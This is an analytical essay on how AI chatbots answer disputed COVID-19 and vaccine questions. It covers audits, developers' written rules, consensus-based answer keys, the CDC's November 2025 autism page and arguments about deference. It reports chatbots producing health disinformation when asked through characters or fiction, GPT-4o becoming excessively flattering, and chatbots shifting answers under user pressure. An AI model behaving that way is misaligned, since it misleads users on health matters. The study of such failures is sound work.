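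Llama's reaction to sceptics is not clearly good. A user's doubt is not evidence about the climate, so a well-calibrated model would express the same confidence to believers and sceptics. Extra insistence does little harm where the evidence is overwhelming, but on the origin of COVID-19 it could turn "most experts think an animal origin is more likely" into a flat denial that a laboratory accident was possible. Cheon did not test any open question, so it is unclear whether models do this.

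### Audits of commercial chatbots

Outside researchers also audit chatbots by asking them a fixed list of questions and grading the answers. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) tested seven chatbots on nine conspiracy theories in November 2024. These included old theories, such as that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and new ones, such as that Donald Trump had rigged that month's election. None of the theories was about COVID-19, and developers have since updated or replaced the chatbots.

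Most of the chatbots described the theory and countered it with facts. Google's Gemini gave a stock refusal to 36 of the questions. Grok, the chatbot on X, often presented the theory and the established account as though they had equal standing, especially in a joking "Fun Mode" that X has since removed from its menus.

All the chatbots were less firm about the assassination of President Kennedy and tended to set out several possibilities without choosing one. FitzGerald and colleagues think this is probably because many questions about the killing are unresolved. They still criticise the chatbots for it, because people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others.

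Similarly, an auditor who classed the lab-leak hypothesis as a conspiracy theory would mark down the answer "possible, but most experts think it less likely", even though it is close to what experts told Ackerman and colleagues in their survey.

An audit published in *BMJ Open* did include vaccines. In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five fields, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. They rated 49.6 per cent of the 250 answers "problematic", and one fault was hedging that put scientific and unscientific claims on an equal footing, according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers*. That is a fault when the question is settled, but a correct answer includes some hedging when the evidence is weak or mixed.

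Some audits avoid the difficulty by testing only clear falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten "provably false" claims in the news and found that they repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time. A chatbot that always followed official sources would probably do well on such a test, but the result would not show whether it also treated open questions as settled.

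### Answers about COVID-19

The most direct test of how a chatbot answers questions about the virus's origin is small and old. For *ChatGPT Output Regarding Compulsory Vaccination and COVID-19 Vaccine Conspiracy*, Sallam, Salim and colleagues (2023) twice asked ChatGPT, on 14 January 2023, whether the virus was man-made and where it had come from. ChatGPT answered that the virus was natural and had probably reached people through an animal such as a pangolin. It called this "the overwhelming scientific consensus" in one answer, and in another it mentioned that some scientists suspected a laboratory origin but said there was no strong evidence for one.

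Two of the researchers gave these answers, together with one about microchips in vaccines, an average of 3.7 out of 4 for correctness, clarity and conciseness. That score was generous, because ChatGPT had no basis for presenting the pangolin as part of an overwhelming consensus when nobody had found an infected source animal of any species. It was right that most scientists favoured a natural origin and that the man-made claim had little support. The researchers wanted to know whether ChatGPT would reject conspiracy theories, and they did not lower their scores for an unsupported detail in answers that did.

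Other early tests started from official statements. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health*, two experts rated ChatGPT's answers to 11 vaccination myths listed by WHO 85.4 per cent accurate. The myths were about vaccination in general, and the test measured how well ChatGPT could explain WHO's position, not how it would respond if WHO stated that position too confidently.

More recent evidence comes from individual conversations. Just Facts, an advocacy group, asked four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions in 2026 and marked the answers against its own key. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) describes asking Claude, as a follow-up, whether more people had died in the vaccine or placebo groups of the main Pfizer and Moderna trials. Claude chose the vaccine groups. The better answer was "about the same", because about 0.1 per cent of people had died in each group and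 the difference was not statistically significant.

Claude also acknowledged that the difference was not significant, but claimed that real-world evidence had later "reversed" it. Just Facts objected that such evidence is prone to bias. Claude then thanked the group for the correction and blamed its deference to institutional consensus.

Just Facts was right about the wording, since later studies cannot reverse a difference that nobody had established. But the possibility of bias does not make observational studies worthless, and trials with so few deaths could not settle the question either. Claude's explanation of its mistake is also poor evidence that deference caused it. A language model generates explanations the same way it generates other text, so they may not describe how it produced the earlier answer.

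In Silent Lunch's *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs*, David Zweig, a journalist who has criticised pandemic policy, describes asking several chatbots about the origin of the pandemic. Gemini answered that the weight of evidence strongly favoured a natural origin and cited Wikipedia, whose entry described the idea of a laboratory leak as speculation unsupported by evidence. ChatGPT also leaned towards a natural origin, while Grok was more neutral. Gemini and ChatGPT both shifted their answers after Zweig argued with them.

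This is a single anecdote, and Zweig did not repeat the conversations under controlled conditions. Gemini's first answer was close to the view in *Virology under the Microscope*, a statement by virologists that an animal origin has the strongest supporting evidence. The word "strongly" was harder to justify, and Wikipedia's wording was stronger than the conclusion of WHO's advisers, who could not rule out an accident. The example shows how a chatbot can adopt the confidence of a page it retrieves.

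The later shift is harder to interpret. Zweig told Gemini to change its answer only if it found his points persuasive, but Gemini may not have followed that instruction. A fairer test would have someone argue just as persistently for an animal origin, to see whether the chatbot moved as far in that direction.

No published audit appears to have systematically tested current chatbots on whether masks reduce infection, where the virus came from or whether vaccinated people transmit it. Nobody therefore knows how often these chatbots repeat the overstatements of 2020 and 2021 or treat weak claims as equal to strong ones. If ChronoEvo is a guide, a good model will usually recognise that the advice has changed. Its more likely error is to leave out a qualification, such as the type of mask or the variant of the virus.

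An audit of open questions would need a fair account of how far experts disagree, and models may be able to help produce one. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined high-temperature superconductivity, whose mechanism physicists have debated for decades. The researchers had models read about 18,000 highly cited papers and score how far each one supported nine competing explanations. The results matched much of what specialists knew, and in a check of 50 papers, the results changed little when the researchers reworded the instructions.

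Cheng and colleagues supplied the papers, so their study does not show that a chatbot would describe the disagreement fairly from memory. The method also measures what researchers have published, which is a less reliable guide when important records are missing, as they are for the origin of COVID-19.

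## Developers' rules and scoring: where consensus is built into AI systems

Developers influence how a chatbot handles a disputed claim by writing rules for its behaviour and by scoring its answers in training and tests. Most of the rules call for answers that fit the evidence. When developers score answers, they more often look at whether an answer agrees with experts, because that is much easier to check.

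### Written rules on disputed facts

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its model Claude. Anthropic published the document on 21 January 2026 and uses it in training. In the passage on honesty, Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even where this puts Claude "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Anthropic also asks Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and not to give vague answers to avoid controversy.

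A chatbot that followed this rule in March 2021 could have told users that the CDC's director had overstated what vaccination does to transmission. But a model that follows the rule can still reach a wrong answer if it misreads the studies.

Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views or making everyone's views alike, because Claude talks to a very large number of people at once. A chatbot could mislead as many people by confidently rejecting a sound consensus as by confidently repeating an official mistake.

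More detailed instructions could bring back some deference. Anthropic may give Claude specific guidelines, such as how to weigh search results of differing reliability, and may use some of them in training without publishing them widely. A guideline that ranked government health sites above all other pages would make Claude more deferential than the constitution suggests. Anthropic says that its guidelines should never conflict with the constitution, and that it will work to update the constitution if they do.

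OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises several times a year. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". Where there are several views, models should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

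A claim's acceptance usually matches the evidence for it, but the lab-leak hypothesis was an exception. In spring 2020, few prominent scientists publicly accepted that a laboratory accident was plausible, although the published evidence against one was thin. A model that went by acceptance would have mentioned the idea briefly, if at all, while one that went by evidence would have treated it as unlikely but open. OpenAI did not specify whether acceptance or evidence should count for more when they conflict.

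The same version warned against "false neutrality" (similar to false balance) when there is no valid opposing perspective. To apply that warning, a model must first determine whether the opposing view is valid, which is what people disagree about.

OpenAI's rules differ more clearly from the platforms' on whether a subject may be discussed at all. OpenAI treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a way of pushing an agenda, because refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. Facebook deleted posts that called the virus man-made, but a chatbot following the Model Spec would have had to discuss the claim and explain why most scientists rejected it.

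Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can change this default. In one Model Spec example, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies. A health agency could presumably commission a chatbot that gives only the agency's position. In ChatGPT, OpenAI does not let third parties introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions.

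OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the whole text around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The October 2025 version had the same weakness on disputed facts, since its example of a factual question was whether the Earth is flat.

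xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the opposite approach to authority. In May 2025 it began to publish Grok's system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before a user's message. One of them told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Read literally, this forbids only *blind* deference, which Anthropic's rule forbids too. But a general instruction to be sceptical lowers a model's trust in every mainstream source, whether or not that source has earned it. Official bodies were right about most of the claims that platforms banned, so a uniform discount would have produced more errors than it prevented.

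Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app come closest to a rule that ties answers to consensus. They say that Gemini should not produce inaccurate information that could seriously harm someone's health, such as medical information that conflicts with "established scientific or medical consensus" or with evidence-based practice. The word "established" would exclude a view that officials adopted before researchers had studied the question, but the guidelines do not explain how to tell such a view from an established consensus.

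When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. That aim suits policy questions, but on factual questions it can lead to false balance. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal chatbot standards had allowed false medical information because no policy required accuracy. At the time, Meta was still deleting users' false claims about vaccines. Governments also impose requirements, and a US executive order of July 2025 calls for truthful models in federal purchasing.

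### Rules on paper and answers in practice

A developer's rules are not enough to tell how its chatbot will answer. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star" and introduce tests of how closely the company's models follow it. When OpenAI reorganised the document, it acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

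*SpecEval* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, also reports significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. It cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become excessively flattering. A model trained to please may agree both with a user who doubts a sound consensus and with a user who exaggerates it.

Ordinary product updates can also change how cautious a model's answers sound. In March 2026 OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant model to use fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". On questions about masks or the origin of the virus, a caveat such as "nobody has tested this" may be the most important part of the answer. Whether the update removed useful caveats along with unnecessary ones depends on how OpenAI's raters told them apart.

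### How agreement with experts became a score

Developers need people to mark a medical chatbot's answers, and it is natural to ask doctors whether those answers agree with the consensus. Google researchers had clinicians judge this, among other things, for Med-PaLM, an early medical model they described in 2022. The clinicians found that 92.6 per cent of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with the scientific and clinical consensus, compared with 61.9 per cent of answers from the model it was built from and 92.9 per cent of answers written by clinicians.

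The raters could also record that there was no consensus, but the headline figure still rewarded agreement with the consensus where there was one. A developer who adjusts a model to raise that figure will usually make the model more accurate, but also less likely to depart from the consensus in the few cases when it should.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses more detailed marking. For OpenAI, 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and another model checks which ones an answer meets. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. A smaller version uses only 34 criteria, each of which several physicians agreed was important.

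"Consensus" here means that physicians agree on what a good answer contains, which can include an admission of uncertainty. Suppose the criteria give an answer about vaccination and transmission 7 points for saying that vaccination lowers the risk of infecting others and 5 for saying that the protection is incomplete, but deduct 6 for saying that vaccinated people cannot carry the virus. An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 12 out of 12, while one that meets only the first and adds the CDC director's March 2021 remark that vaccinated people do not carry the virus scores 1.

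These criteria are invented, and the score depends on who writes them and when. A physician who trusted the director and wrote them on the day of her interview might have given points for the remark instead of deducting them. HealthBench also includes conversations that test how models respond to uncertainty, which a right-or-wrong answer key cannot do.

The *BMJ Open* audit of five chatbots, which rated about half of their 250 answers problematic, relied on consensus in two ways. For closed questions, the researchers set answers in advance, often only one per question, to match the scientific consensus. They also checked every answer for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. BMJ Group reports that an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance.

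That definition is sensible for the subjects the researchers chose. A cancer patient who reads that a special diet and chemotherapy are both respectable options may choose the diet and die as a result. According to CIDRAP, two experts in each field rated the answers, and the chatbots did best on vaccines and worst on nutrition. Health agencies have published a great deal of clear advice on vaccines, while much popular writing on nutrition is poor, so these results are roughly what one would expect if the chatbots were reproducing their training text.

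Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. Many of these questions asked for a list of some kind, and a chatbot asked to list treatments may include weak ones to fill it. The questions were also designed to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so half is probably too high for ordinary use.

The researchers criticised the chatbots for false balance and for answering with great confidence and few caveats. To judge whether an answer is too confident or too hesitant, an auditor needs to know how strong the evidence is, and an answer key that records only the consensus answer doesn't include that.

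### How a key penalises an answer that is right too early

Suppose a developer compiles an answer key in early March 2020 from official health advice. One question is whether masks help protect healthy members of the public, and the answer in the key is no. A model answers that masks probably help somewhat, because they filter particles, but that nobody has run a trial for this virus. The marker checks this against the key and counts it as wrong, or as false balance. If the developer uses the scores for training, the model becomes a little more likely to answer no next time.

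When the CDC begins recommending face coverings on 3 April 2020, someone corrects the answer key. The model's earlier answer would now be marked correct, but training has already pushed the model away from it. Developers rarely re-mark old answers, so nobody learns that the model had been right.

Scoring a model's confidence instead of a plain yes or no reduces the damage from an answer key that later changes. One common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that gives a 60 per cent probability that masks help scores 0.36 under the March key, which says no, and 0.16 under a later key that says yes. A model that is certain they do not help scores 0 in March and 1 later. The cautious model scores worse in March but better on average, with 0.26 against 0.5.

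The fault is partly in how the developer compiled this key. A fair survey of researchers, unlike the official advice, might well have produced "unknown", and the model's answer would have counted as correct under a key with that option. Such a key would not help where experts had agreed and were wrong.

Such cases are uncommon, which is the best argument for using answer keys based on consensus. Suppose the key is right on 950 of 1,000 questions. A mediocre model contradicts it on 95 of those 950 and on 25 of the 50 where the key is wrong. The model is right in 25 of these 120 disagreements, or 21 per cent, so marking every disagreement as an error would be correct about four times in five.

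As models improve, they are more likely to be right when they disagree with the key. Suppose a much better model differs from the key on only 1 per cent of the 950 questions the key gets right, and gives the right answer to 40 of the 50 it gets wrong. The model then disagrees with the key about 50 times and is right in roughly 80 per cent of those cases. These numbers are assumptions, but they show why a key that works well for weak models can hold back strong ones. A developer could ask experts to recheck each question on which a strong model disagrees with the key, which would take a few days for 50 questions.

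### When the CDC's position left the consensus

During the pandemic, the official position and the expert consensus were usually close enough that a developer could treat them as the same. On 19 November 2025 they diverged on whether vaccines cause autism, one of the most heavily studied questions in vaccine safety. Until then the CDC had stated on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. It revised the page to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism.

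Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change. No new study prompted it. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. Two chatbots could therefore have cited the CDC and given opposite answers, if one retrieved the heading and the other retrieved the text below it.

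The revised wording exploits the difference between "no evidence that X" and "X is false". No study can rule out a very small effect, but researchers have looked very hard for a link between vaccines and autism. Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children and reported in 2019 that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were 7 per cent less likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not. The confidence interval ran from 15 per cent less likely to 2 per cent more likely. If the study was sound, any increase in risk from that vaccine is very small.

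The page had a slightly better point about other infant vaccines, which researchers have studied less directly. Reviews for the US government had found too little evidence to judge whether some of them cause autism. Since then, a 2025 study by Andersson and colleagues of about 1.2 million Danish children has found no increase in autism among those who had received more aluminium, an ingredient of several vaccines given in early childhood. WHO's committee on vaccine safety reviewed the research again and reaffirmed in December 2025 that it showed no causal link.

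The expert consensus therefore did not change. A system tied to it would have answered on both 18 and 20 November that vaccines do not cause autism. A system tied to the CDC would have given that answer on the 18th and withdrawn it on the 20th. A rule that named local health authorities, as YouTube's does, would have produced different answers for American and British parents.

Anthropic's clause about official bodies suits this case well because it lets the model keep its answer and explain that the CDC now says something different. Under OpenAI's wording, the result depends on whether the CDC still counts as a reliable source. Weighting views in proportion to their acceptance and evidence would favour the old answer, but a search tool that ranks pages by website reputation would tend to put the CDC near the top.

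The change can also mislead a chatbot that accepts a user's premise. Someone might ask why the CDC admitted that vaccines cause autism, when the page said only that studies had not ruled this out. A good answer has to correct the premise as well as describe the dispute. OpenAI's August 2026 clarification on unsupported premises concerns questions of this kind.

### What chatbots did a week later

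The best record of chatbot behaviour from that time comes from a study with a different purpose, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026). It tested six chatbots between 27 and 30 November 2025, eight to eleven days after the CDC changed its page. Each chatbot received 90 requests for health disinformation across six topics, including the claims that vaccines cause autism and that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. Thirty requests were direct, 30 used a character and 30 used fiction.

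Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented a false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer. They based their decisions on their own expertise and the established scientific consensus, so this test too scored answers against consensus. The table gives the number of answers they counted as disinformation.

| Chatbot and model | Direct (of 30) | Character (of 30) | Fiction (of 30) | Total (of 90) |
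|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 |

ChatGPT and Claude never presented the autism claim as fact, so the CDC's new page had not made them willing to write it. This is only weak evidence that they would resist an official position, because the CDC had not said that vaccines cause autism, and even a chatbot that followed the agency closely could have refused. A refusal also counted as a pass, so the results do not show what either chatbot would have told a worried parent who asked sincerely.

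The results show that a written rule guarantees little. Google's guidelines refer to medical consensus, and Gemini turned down every direct request, yet it complied with 58 of 60 indirect ones. Google could argue that a story in which a character makes a false claim is not medical information, but a user could copy the text and post it as fact. Microsoft's Copilot ran on an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT's but complied with two thirds of the requests that ChatGPT resisted. The instructions and filters around a model may therefore matter as much as the model itself, although the two model versions also differed.

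Copilot had rejected every direct request in a similar test in 2023, when it used GPT-4. As Modi and colleagues point out, safeguards can change substantially when a company updates its product, so an audit describes a chatbot only at the time of the test.

### Official advice that is not a factual claim

Later, American health bodies disagreed with each other, which raised a different problem. In January 2026 the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating every child. For example, it stopped recommending the flu and rotavirus vaccines for all children and left the decision to parents and doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, continued to recommend both vaccines.

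As with masks in 2020, two bodies can agree on the facts and still advise differently. If a parent asks which vaccines the CDC recommends, the right answer is the CDC's list, whatever other experts think of it. If the parent asks which vaccines a baby should have, a chatbot that gives only the CDC's list or only the paediatricians' list, without naming the source, hides the disagreement. If the answer key has only one correct list, a chatbot would score well for reciting that list and lose marks for giving both and explaining why they differ.

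## Arguments: does the record count against AI deference?

People who cite the pandemic as a reason not to build consensus-bound systems need five premises:

1. On masks, the origin of the virus and vaccine transmission, the authorities or the experts were wrong or overconfident.
2. Platforms that deferred to them suppressed statements that were true or reasonable.
3. A consensus-bound system would have repeated the same mistakes.
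4. Those mistakes cost more than the false answers that deference prevents.
5. Developers have a workable alternative that makes fewer costly mistakes.

### Experts and officials

Officials overstated the evidence on all three claims, but it is harder to show that an expert consensus was wrong. When the US Surgeon General dismissed masks in February 2020, there was no informed consensus for him to report, and the CDC soon qualified its director's remark about vaccinated people. The closest case to a failed consensus is the spring 2020 dismissal of a possible laboratory accident, which went well beyond the published genetic evidence.

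Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, asks when outsiders may infer from expert agreement that a claim is true. He gives three conditions: the experts share the same standards of evidence, several different lines of evidence seem to point the same way, and the people who agree are socially diverse. Agreement can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The agreement that vaccines do not cause autism meets them well, since researchers have tested the idea in very large populations and for more than one vaccine ingredient. The agreement that COVID-19 did not come from a laboratory accident met them poorly, because it depended mostly on one line of evidence, the comparison of genomes.

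Experts sometimes agree in public for reasons other than evidence. Miller cites a 1956 report on atomic radiation that leading geneticists wrote for the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists disagreed about how much radiation was safe but hid this, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty. A language model would have trouble detecting such a case because it learns from what people publish, which would leave out the disagreement.

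Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton University, make a broader charge against pandemic experts in *In Covid's Wake* (2025). They argue, according to the Boston Globe's *The case against Anthony Fauci*, that officials pressed for lockdowns although experts had warned for years that there was little evidence for them. The Claremont Review of Books reports that the book describes the American restrictions as more sweeping than any in earlier Western pandemic plans. A sympathetic review for the Cato Institute adds that the epidemiologist D. A. Henderson and others had expected such measures to have little effect on the virus and to do great damage to health, livelihoods and children's development.

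If Macedo and Lee are right, officials went wrong by abandoning a consensus, so their account is weak evidence against following one. By April 2020, a chatbot that followed official positions would have defended lockdowns, whereas the research literature of 2019 would have led it to advise against them.

In *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid*, Joshua Weitz replies that Macedo and Lee's book misrepresents what happened, and that lower infection rates in 2020, followed by vaccines in 2021, probably saved a million or more American lives. His figure combines both causes, so it cannot show what the restrictions would have achieved alone, but he values the restrictions mainly because they held infections down until vaccines arrived. Experts writing before 2020 had little reason to expect a vaccine within a year, so their advice may have been sound for the pandemics they had in mind but wrong for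 this one.

*Reflections and Revisionism*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, says the book blames a "laptop class" of remote workers, chiefly public health experts, academics and progressives. Closures did less harm to people who could work at home. If such people dominated the advice, the experts did not meet Miller's condition of social diversity. That would cast more doubt on their judgement that the benefits of closures outweighed the harms than on their account of how the virus spreads.

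The first premise therefore holds for official positions but only partly for expert consensus. It counts most against AI systems that treat an agency's current statement as the truth.

### What agreement among experts proves

Philosophers have long asked how a non-specialist should choose between experts who disagree. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence such a person can use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record.

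A chatbot can read the technical arguments on both sides, which most of its users cannot, though it may still weigh them badly. It can also look for conflicts of interest. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profits and 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. But when the *Lancet* letter appeared in February 2020, a chatbot could not have taken the organiser's conflict of interest into account, because the journal did not publish a full disclosure until 16 months later.

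Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. Someone who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Early in a pandemic, few predictions about the new disease can be checked yet. A health agency's long record on measles is good evidence of its reliability on measles, but weaker evidence for a virus discovered last month.

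Counting the experts who agree on a claim can overstate the evidence for it. Suppose each expert endorses a claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. One endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, so someone who started with even odds should now be 80 per cent confident. Three independent endorsements multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises confidence to 98 per cent. But if the second and third experts are repeating the first, confidence should stay at 80 per cent.

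Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. The second expert need only be partly independent of the first. If the second expert agrees 90 per cent of the time when the first is right and 60 per cent of the time when the first is wrong, agreement raises the odds that the claim is true from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, and confidence from 80 to 86 per cent.

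David Coady disputes the general principle in *When experts disagree* (2006), arguing that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Zach Barnett reaches a result similar to Goldman's with a different argument. He argues that if anyone could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of their beliefs alone.

Counting health agencies, signatures or web pages can overstate the independent support for a claim. If a chatbot finds 20 pages repeating WHO's advice, they count as one opinion unless the people who wrote the other 19 checked the evidence. A system that only tallied sources in March 2020 would have been far too confident about masks. Tracing each page back to the underlying studies would have shown that there were almost none.

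### Whether the famous failures are typical

Platforms did suppress some reasonable statements, such as Jay Bhattacharya's remark about masks on children. Defenders of deference reply that critics always pick the same few examples. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had changed its position on at least two of about 80 banned claims. Few retrospectives cover the claims that stayed false, such as the claims that vaccines make people magnetic or contain microchips.

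This is a strong objection to the view that expert consensus is generally unreliable, but a weaker one to the claim that systems bound to consensus fail on questions that qualified people could reasonably dispute. Suppose that qualified people never disputed 60 of the 80 claims and could reasonably have disputed the other 20. If both reversals were among those 20, the failure rate would be 2.5 per cent for the whole list but 10 per cent for the disputable claims. This split is hypothetical, and the true number of claims that deserved a second look is unknown because Meta never rechecked its list.

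The disputed questions also had three features that a developer could have recognised at the time. The disease was new, direct studies were scarce, and the officials describing the evidence were also trying to influence what people did. Where all three are present, a developer has reason to make a system defer less, while keeping its deference on questions such as whether bleach cures disease.

Another reply is that following experts is still better than judging for oneself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that a layperson who tries to settle a technical dispute has extremely poor prospects, because training gives experts a significant edge. That is right for most people on most medical questions. Someone who followed official health advice throughout the pandemic would have made some mistakes about masks but would also have been vaccinated, which mattered far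 more.

But a developer can choose a middle course between obeying an agency and trusting a layperson's hunch. A chatbot can report what most experts think, how sure they are and what they have studied, relying on them for nearly all its information without treating their conclusion as beyond question. How readily it should go further and reject a consensus based on its own reading of the studies depends on how well it reads them. Chatbots still have only a short record on new disputes, and most models in Tang and Lin's tests deferred too easily to a supposed specialist.

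### Answering and deleting

Someone might accept everything critics say about YouTube and still deny that it applies to chatbots, because a chatbot that gives a poor answer does not take down anyone's video or close anyone's account. The user can search elsewhere, and the person with the minority view can still publish it.

The difference between platforms and chatbots is real, but it gives a developer less reason than a platform to suppress a reasonable claim. Meta deleted posts partly because its fact-checkers could not keep up. A chatbot writes each answer afresh and can easily add that nobody has tested a claim yet. It can also state the consensus and the main doubt in the same reply, which a moderator choosing whether to delete a post cannot do.

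In some ways a chatbot's mistakes could do more damage. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warned in *Truthful AI* (2021), before the first popular chatbots, that a single system could tell falsehoods to millions of people. Honest mistakes can spread just as widely. Suppose ten million people each take the same question to a different adviser, and each adviser is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the advisers err independently, about one million people get a wrong answer, and most of them know somebody who heard the right one. If everyone instead asks one model with the same error rate, all ten million are misled on one question in ten.

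Real models' answers vary with the wording of the question, so they would not fail quite so uniformly. A company can also correct one model faster than a health ministry can retrain every doctor. But the correction doesn't help people who already have an answer and see no reason to ask again.

Second opinions also lose value, because developers train competing chatbots on much of the same text and the chatbots may retrieve the same official page. If a user asks two of them and both repeat the page's mistake, the user becomes more confident for no good reason. Goldman and Barnett were writing about people, so applying their reasoning to chatbots is an analogy. Researchers would have to measure how often chatbots' errors on disputed medical questions coincide.

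A chatbot's omissions are also harder to appeal than Meta's deletions. Meta could correct wrongful deletions because the people who posted the material knew about them and could object. Someone who asks a chatbot where the virus came from is not told that the answer leaves out the possibility of a laboratory accident, and the scientist whose view was omitted does not know about the conversation. Outsiders can put the same question to the chatbot themselves, an advantage over those who tried to study Meta's deletions. Regular public audits could replace some of what individual appeals achieved, provided the company did not change the model between the complaint and the test.

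An AI system required to defer to consensus would therefore probably have repeated the overstatements if its developer had made it follow official pages. It could have avoided them if it had followed a fair summary of the research instead.

### When suppression pays

Those mistakes may do more or less harm than the falsehoods that deference prevents, depending on the claim. Let *q* be the probability that a claim is true, *D* the harm avoided by suppressing it if it is false, and *C* the harm done by suppressing it if it is true. The expected benefit of suppression is (1 − *q*)*D* and the expected harm is *qC*, so suppression does more good than harm only if *q* is below *D*/(*C* + *D*).

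The threshold is 0.8 if leaving up a falsehood does four times as much harm as suppressing a truth, and 0.2 if the ratio is reversed. The table applies both thresholds to three claims. The probability for the laboratory accident is the average answer in the 2024 survey of experts, and the other two are illustrative.

| Claim | Probability that it is true | If falsehoods cost four times as much | If suppressed truths cost four times as much |
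|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking bleach cures COVID-19 | 0.001 | Suppress | Suppress |
| The virus came from a research-related accident | 0.21 | Suppress | Allow |
| Cloth masks do not reduce infection | 0.5 | Suppress | Allow |

The bleach claim is easy to judge because every plausible weighting of the harms gives the same result. On the other two claims, people who agree completely about the evidence can still disagree about suppression because they weigh the harms differently.

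Some of the people the Oversight Board consulted argued that any mistakes must be on the side of saving lives, which means they wanted a high value for *D* relative to *C*. That is understandable in an emergency, but a ratio of four to one would justify suppressing a claim that is 75 per cent likely to be true. Probably few of them would have accepted that, which suggests they assumed the listed claims were almost certainly false.

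Platforms can also overestimate *D* by counting all the harm that a false claim does instead of only the harm that suppression prevents. Suppose a false claim does 4 units of harm, suppressing a truth does 1 unit, and deletion prevents only a quarter of the false claim's harm because people find the claim elsewhere. Then *D* is 1 instead of 4, and the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The studies of Facebook and Twitter leave the true fraction very uncertain.

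*C* is easy to underestimate because much of it is invisible. If a platform suppresses a true claim, fewer people test it, and the mistake lasts longer. *q* may also be wrong if it comes from the authority whose judgement is in question. If an agency gives a claim a 2 per cent chance of being true when a fair reading of the evidence would give 25 per cent, suppression can look justified under either ratio when it is justified only under the first.

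### Reporting a probability instead

The calculation so far includes only two options, suppressing a claim or letting it stand. A chatbot can also tell the user how likely the claim is, and different users can then act differently.

In a hypothetical case from the spring of 2021, one vaccinated person is visiting a frail grandmother and another is meeting healthy friends. The evidence gives a 30 per cent chance that vaccinated people can readily pass on the virus. Taking a test removes the risk, but its inconvenience counts as a loss of 1 unit for each person. If vaccinated people can readily transmit the virus, skipping the test leads to an average loss of 20 units for the first person and 2 for the second. The numbers are invented, and the table gives the expected losses.

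| What the chatbot tells them | Visiting grandmother | Meeting friends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
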